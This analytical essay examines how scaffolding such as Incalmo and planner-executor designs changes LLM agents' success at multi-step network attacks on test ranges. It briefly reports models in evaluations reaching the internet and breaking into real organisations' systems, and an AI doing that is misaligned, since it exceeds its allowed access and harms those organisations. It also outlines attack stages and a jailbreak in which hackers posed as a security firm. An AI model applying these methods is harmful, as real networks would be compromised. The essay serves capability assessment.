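| Find information | Searches common folders on a captured machine for passwords and important data |
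| Move to another machine | Finds an exploit that matches a known flaw, runs it and sets up remote control |
| Escalate privileges | Finds and runs an exploit that gives full control of the machine |
| Exfiltrate data | Works out the shortest route back to the attacker and copies the data along it |

Three services support these tasks. One stores everything the attack has discovered, so the model can look up facts when needed instead of keeping them in context. Another uses those facts to find possible routes to a given target. The third, a control server, maintains the connections to captured machines. Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of code, compared with 91 for the Illinois agent that exploited published vulnerabilities.

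In one attack on the Equifax copy, Sonnet 4 requested a scan, which found two web servers with a known flaw. It had Incalmo take over one of them, but that server gave it no way further into the network. The model then chose the other server and requested a search, which found login details for the databases. It moved on to the databases and requested their data, which Incalmo copied out through a web server. Copying all 48 databases took 54 minutes.

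Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the plain terminal. With Incalmo, it succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. But even over five attempts combined, it reached every target on only nine networks and at least half the targets on 21. With the plain terminal, it never reached more than 24% of the targets on any network.

Other models used Incalmo on the ten networks from the first test.

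| Set-up | Networks with at least one target taken, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Plain terminal, GPT-4o | 0 |
| Plain terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| Plain terminal, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 |
| Incalmo, each of ten models | 6 to 9 |
| Incalmo, model can't query the services | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Incalmo, small actions instead of the five tasks | 0 |

GPT-4o was one of the ten models, so it went from no networks to at least six. Singer and colleagues give its score as eight, but that figure may be for the smaller GPT-4o mini, because they compare it with the three that mini scored when it couldn't query the services. Either way, this is the largest effect of scaffolding on a GPT-4-class model in any of these studies.

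### How much of the attack the layer performs

The two systems used the same model, number of attempts and 75-minute limit, so the difference between 3 networks and 37 comes from Incalmo. But Incalmo's software carries out much of the attack itself. It finds the flaws, chooses and runs the exploits, keeps the connections open and gets the data out. The model decides what to do next and where. With Incalmo, GPT-4o wrote an average of only about 3,200 tokens per attack.

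This matters in a long attack because small error rates compound. Singer and colleagues count 246 tasks in the full solution to the Equifax network, although elsewhere in the paper they give 104 as the most for any network. An agent that got each of 246 tasks right 99% of the time would complete them all only 8% of the time. Most of those tasks repeat the same few actions on 48 databases. With Incalmo, the model can write one loop to cover them, and ordinary software then repeats the actions without making new typing errors.

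Ready-made exploits alone were not enough. In one ablation, the researchers replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, and still let the model query the services. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. This version did worse than the plain terminal, which let Sonnet 4 improvise, so the fixed set of actions may itself have been a handicap.

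In another test, on three networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned the tasks and also carried them out in place of Incalmo's software, with at most ten interactions per task. When it carried out all five kinds of task, it failed on every network. When it carried out only the moves between machines and the software did the rest, it succeeded on all three. The researchers also thought it showed promise at scanning, escalating privileges and copying data out. These results are also consistent with failures compounding across tasks. If a model completed each kind of task 80% of the time, it would complete all five only 33% of the time.

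The planning model's contribution is less clear. Small and large models had fairly similar scores, which suggests that the software mattered more than the model's judgement. A useful control would be a program that requested the five tasks in a fixed order on every machine, without a language model. The researchers did not run such a control, although the service that finds routes already does part of the planning. Caldera is not an adequate substitute, because it did not have Incalmo's tasks.

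Some of the models' mistakes suggest that fixed rules might compete well. In some attempts, the planner took one target and stopped, when a query would have shown further routes. Sonnet 4 failed on three networks because it did not account for the fact that a scan from inside the network could show different machines from a scan outside it. The small Claude Haiku 3.5 infected the same 15 web servers twice. Three rules would address these mistakes: continue until no routes remain, scan again from each captured machine, and skip machines already captured.

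Incalmo also suits its tests unusually well because the same team built both. Anthropic acknowledges in its June 2025 summary of an earlier version that some of the tools were made with these scenarios in mind, and that attackers would need to add others to threaten real networks. The 30 generated networks test whether the system can handle a new layout, but their flaws come from a set the researchers chose. Singer and colleagues limit their claim to known vulnerabilities.

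So GPT-4o could direct an attack across a network when other software performed nearly every action. This partly supports Chauvin's exception for a great deal of scaffolding. But he meant scaffolding that helps a model think, whereas Incalmo mainly removes the need for the model to know how to attack.

### GPT-4o with a stronger planner

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito had a stronger model plan the attack and GPT-4o handle the commands. They tested the agent on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines where background programs imitate employees at work. The agent started on a machine inside the network, so it did not have to break in. It also had a list of likely user names and advice on using particular tools.

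OpenAI's reasoning model o1 keeps a task tree like PentestGPT's and chooses the next task. GPT-4o gets up to ten rounds to carry out the task, then reports back to o1, and the program clears GPT-4o's memory. No person takes part during the run.

In each of six two-hour runs, the agent took over at least one user account. Several runs took over the same accounts, so the 11 takeovers involved only five different accounts. The paper reports no run in which the agent gained control of the whole network. On average, the agent still had 6.5 promising leads when time ran out.

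A run cost $23.16 on average, 94% of it for o1. Happe and Cito report $17.47 per compromised account, the average of the six runs' figures. Dividing the total cost by the 11 accounts gives $12.63. Either price is low for a penetration test, although a client would want more than a few compromised accounts.

GPT-4o got 35.9% of its commands wrong, and 94% of its attempts to use one password-cracking program failed. The agent still made progress because it could often correct itself. For example, GPT-4o regularly used the wrong option with a program that searches the network's directory, but that option happened to display the help page, which listed the correct option. Mistakes were harder to correct when the error message was misleading, as when a tool reported a network problem after a wrong password. When GPT-4o could not fix a command, o1 often suggested a fix.

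The division of labour also caused errors. In one case, o1's instructions to GPT-4o for cracking a password left out the scrambled version of the password, so GPT-4o had to look for it on the machine or capture it again. This is similar to the run in which a copy of GPT-4 researched the wrong student because it hadn't been given the university's name. The program also cleared GPT-4o's memory after every task, so the model had to work out the same commands repeatedly.

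The better planner, o1, still got stuck on single tasks. In every run, it gave GPT-4o essentially the same task more than five times in a row at least once. Happe and Cito suggest forcing the planner to move on after a fixed number of rounds.

They also tried using GPT-4o to update the plan, which would have been much cheaper, but in these early trials it caused attacks that needed several steps to fail. They give no numbers, but the finding matters because GPT-4o had planned successfully with Incalmo. The planning was probably easier there because GPT-4o chose among five tasks while a database kept track of the network. On GOAD, the planner had to rewrite a growing text after each task without losing anything important.

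The agent had no interactive terminal, so a program that waited for input stalled the run until a ten-minute limit expired. Chauvin's much smaller agent had the same problem. Happe and Cito published their code and the logs of their runs, so other researchers can check these explanations.

### Newer models with general tools

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of two of its models on the Equifax copy. Given only a terminal on a Kali Linux machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched that machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied all 48 databases.

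Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only the terminal and standard tools. It identified the web software from a scan, recalled a flaw in it and wrote a working exploit. It then found login keys on the web server and used that server to reach the databases. It succeeded in two of five attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 5% to 85%.

Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that current Claude models can carry out such attacks with "only standard, open-source tools", whereas earlier models needed custom tools. The same passage says that Sonnet 4.5 did so on only a minority of the networks. Without the Incalmo toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks Anthropic tested. In the Equifax attack that Anthropic describes in detail,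 Sonnet 4.5 without Incalmo copied at least two databases, far fewer than 3.5 Sonnet copied with it. Incalmo therefore still made a large difference to how much an attack achieved.

The improvement from one model to the next also looks smaller if the comparison includes Sonnet 4. In Singer and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4 had already used a plain terminal to take data from one database on the Equifax copy. The clear improvement is over 3.5 Sonnet, which never found the target.

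Anthropic suggests that 3.5 Sonnet could already reason about strategy, because it succeeded once Incalmo handled the details. In Anthropic's view, the model lacked the specific technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own, including when a first approach failed. The claim about strategy does not fit very well with the model's failure with the terminal, where it never scanned the target, the most basic move in an attack. Incalmo's short list of options includes a scan task, so the list may have helped with strategy as well as technique by showing the model what an attacker can do next.

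### Thirty-two steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a simulated corporate network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI measures how many steps each model completes within a token budget.

| Model | Runs and token limit | Average steps, of 32 | Full attacks |
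|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10 runs to 10 million | below 16 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | below 16 | none |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | below 16 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 runs to 100 million | below 16 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs to 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 runs to 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
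| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 10 runs, up to 100 million | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 10 runs, up to 100 million | not stated | 3 of 10 |

AISI charts the results of GPT-4o and most other older models but doesn't give the figures in its text. They must be below 16, because AISI names Opus 4.6 as the best model after Mythos Preview. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

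GPT-4o had a tenth of the newest models' token budget. Models kept completing more steps as their budgets grew, so GPT-4o might have completed more with a larger one. It probably still would not have matched the newest models, since AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from additional tokens. GPT-4o's budget of ten million tokens was already ample, at about 90 times what it read in an average attack with Incalmo. Attacks with Incalmo needed far fewer tokens because Incalmo's software carried out most of the attack.

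If every step were equally hard, a model would have to complete each one 96.3% of the time, counting retries, to finish 3 of 10 attacks, and 98.4% of the time to finish 6 of 10. But the steps do not seem equally hard. At 96.3% per step, a model would average about 18 steps before getting stuck, while Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. At a constant success rate, that average would mean finishing about 22% of its attacks, but it finished none of ten. Both differences suggest that failures were more common late in the attack, although with only ten runs per model, they could be due to chance.

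Chance could also explain much of the improvement between April and May. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of 20 attacks between them, the newer one would finish at least six of its ten about 18% of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides more evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

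A long task on one system still seems easier than a long attack across several. Six of AISI's separate security tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens each. But it failed at least four of ten attempts at the 20-hour network attack, with a budget up to 40 times as large.

AISI does not compare kinds of scaffolding on its ranges, so the results cannot show how much a planner or attack tools would add for Mythos Preview. They show that a model can now complete a network attack in some attempts, and that its improvement over earlier models need not come from a layer like Incalmo's. AISI describes the agent it used in its separate tasks as simple and expects stronger scaffolding to raise the scores on those tasks.

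### After the first machine

*RangeFactory* (August 2026) offers a larger sample of attacks that span several machines. It describes software that combines individual vulnerable systems into networks and runs complete attacks to check that each network works. The software produced 1,148 networks with 287 different attack routes. In between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs in which the agent broke into the first machine, it failed to complete the rest of the route.

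These failures come from the difficulty of using one machine to reach the next. They cannot come from an inability to break in, because the percentages leave out runs that never got past the first machine, and the researchers confirmed that each route was possible by carrying out a full attack on each network. Agents that got in still completed the route in more than half of their runs. GPT-4o never did so with a plain terminal on Singer and colleagues' networks, but the two sets of networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

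None of these results shows what an agent could do against an active defence. Singer and colleagues' networks have no defenders. AISI's ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Its claim covers small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker can already access.

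The one realistic obstacle in GOAD is that too many wrong passwords lock an account. Happe and Cito told their agent to avoid this, and in one run it split its list of users into groups and tried passwords between other tasks. Lockout is a much weaker defence than a security team that can disconnect a captured machine.

GPT-4o got a third of its commands wrong on GOAD and still made progress, but nobody knows whether it could have done so with defenders watching. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, in which the same attacking agent faces a network with and without defenders run by language models. AISI also plans to add active defences to its tests.

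### Whether Mythos was a large step

Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. Critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's assessment, which Chauvin co-wrote, mentions one of their main arguments, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe.

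AISI's results support the first part of that argument. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack as often as the April version of Mythos Preview did, though half as often as the newer one. But the original improvement wasn't necessarily small just because a rival matched it quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI, using different tests, also estimated that Mythos Preview was several months ahead of trend.

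The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because a model may be able to attack a poorly defended network without anyone using it to cause a disaster. The networks in these tests are also easier to attack than well-defended ones. The critics' argument is therefore more relevant to how much damage to expect than to how far the models had improved. According to Epoch AI, the later Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher on security benchmarks, and the conclusions about Mythos Preview should apply to it too.

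### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign whose targets included banks and governments. The company called the campaign the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention" (quoted in Tangermann, *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test to Trick It*).

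People still played an important part in the campaign. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was running a test for a legitimate security firm. Claude then carried out much of the attack through software that relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, with little custom malware. This setup is closer to Sonnet 4.5 with a terminal than to Incalmo, which has special software for each kind of task.

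The word "substantial" is too vague to establish how much of the work people did. If they approved key steps or redirected Claude when it got stuck, the campaign was not end to end, even if Claude issued nearly all the commands. The results with GPT-4o and human planning showed that a few well-chosen instructions can greatly increase what a model achieves. Full logs of the people's messages would show how much they contributed.

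The account also calls for caution because it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an interest in showing both that its model is powerful and that it can catch people who misuse it. Anthropic's earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5 seem to conflict with the claim, since feedback from its expert testers suggested that the model could not conduct mostly autonomous or advanced operations. The claim and the test results could still both be true, because simple methods may be enough against weakly protected targets, and a large campaign can fail at most of its targets and still do harm.

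A later study by Anthropic suggests that scaffolding matters in real misuse. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they orchestrated the models' work rather than for their technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught. The finding would also be partly circular if the company treated elaborate orchestration as a sign of danger when grading the accounts.

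Models have also broken into real systems without anyone intending a real attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. These targets were more realistic than any cyber range because they were systems belonging to real organisations. But nobody ran the same models with less scaffolding against the same targets, so we can't tell from these incidents how much the scaffolding contributed.
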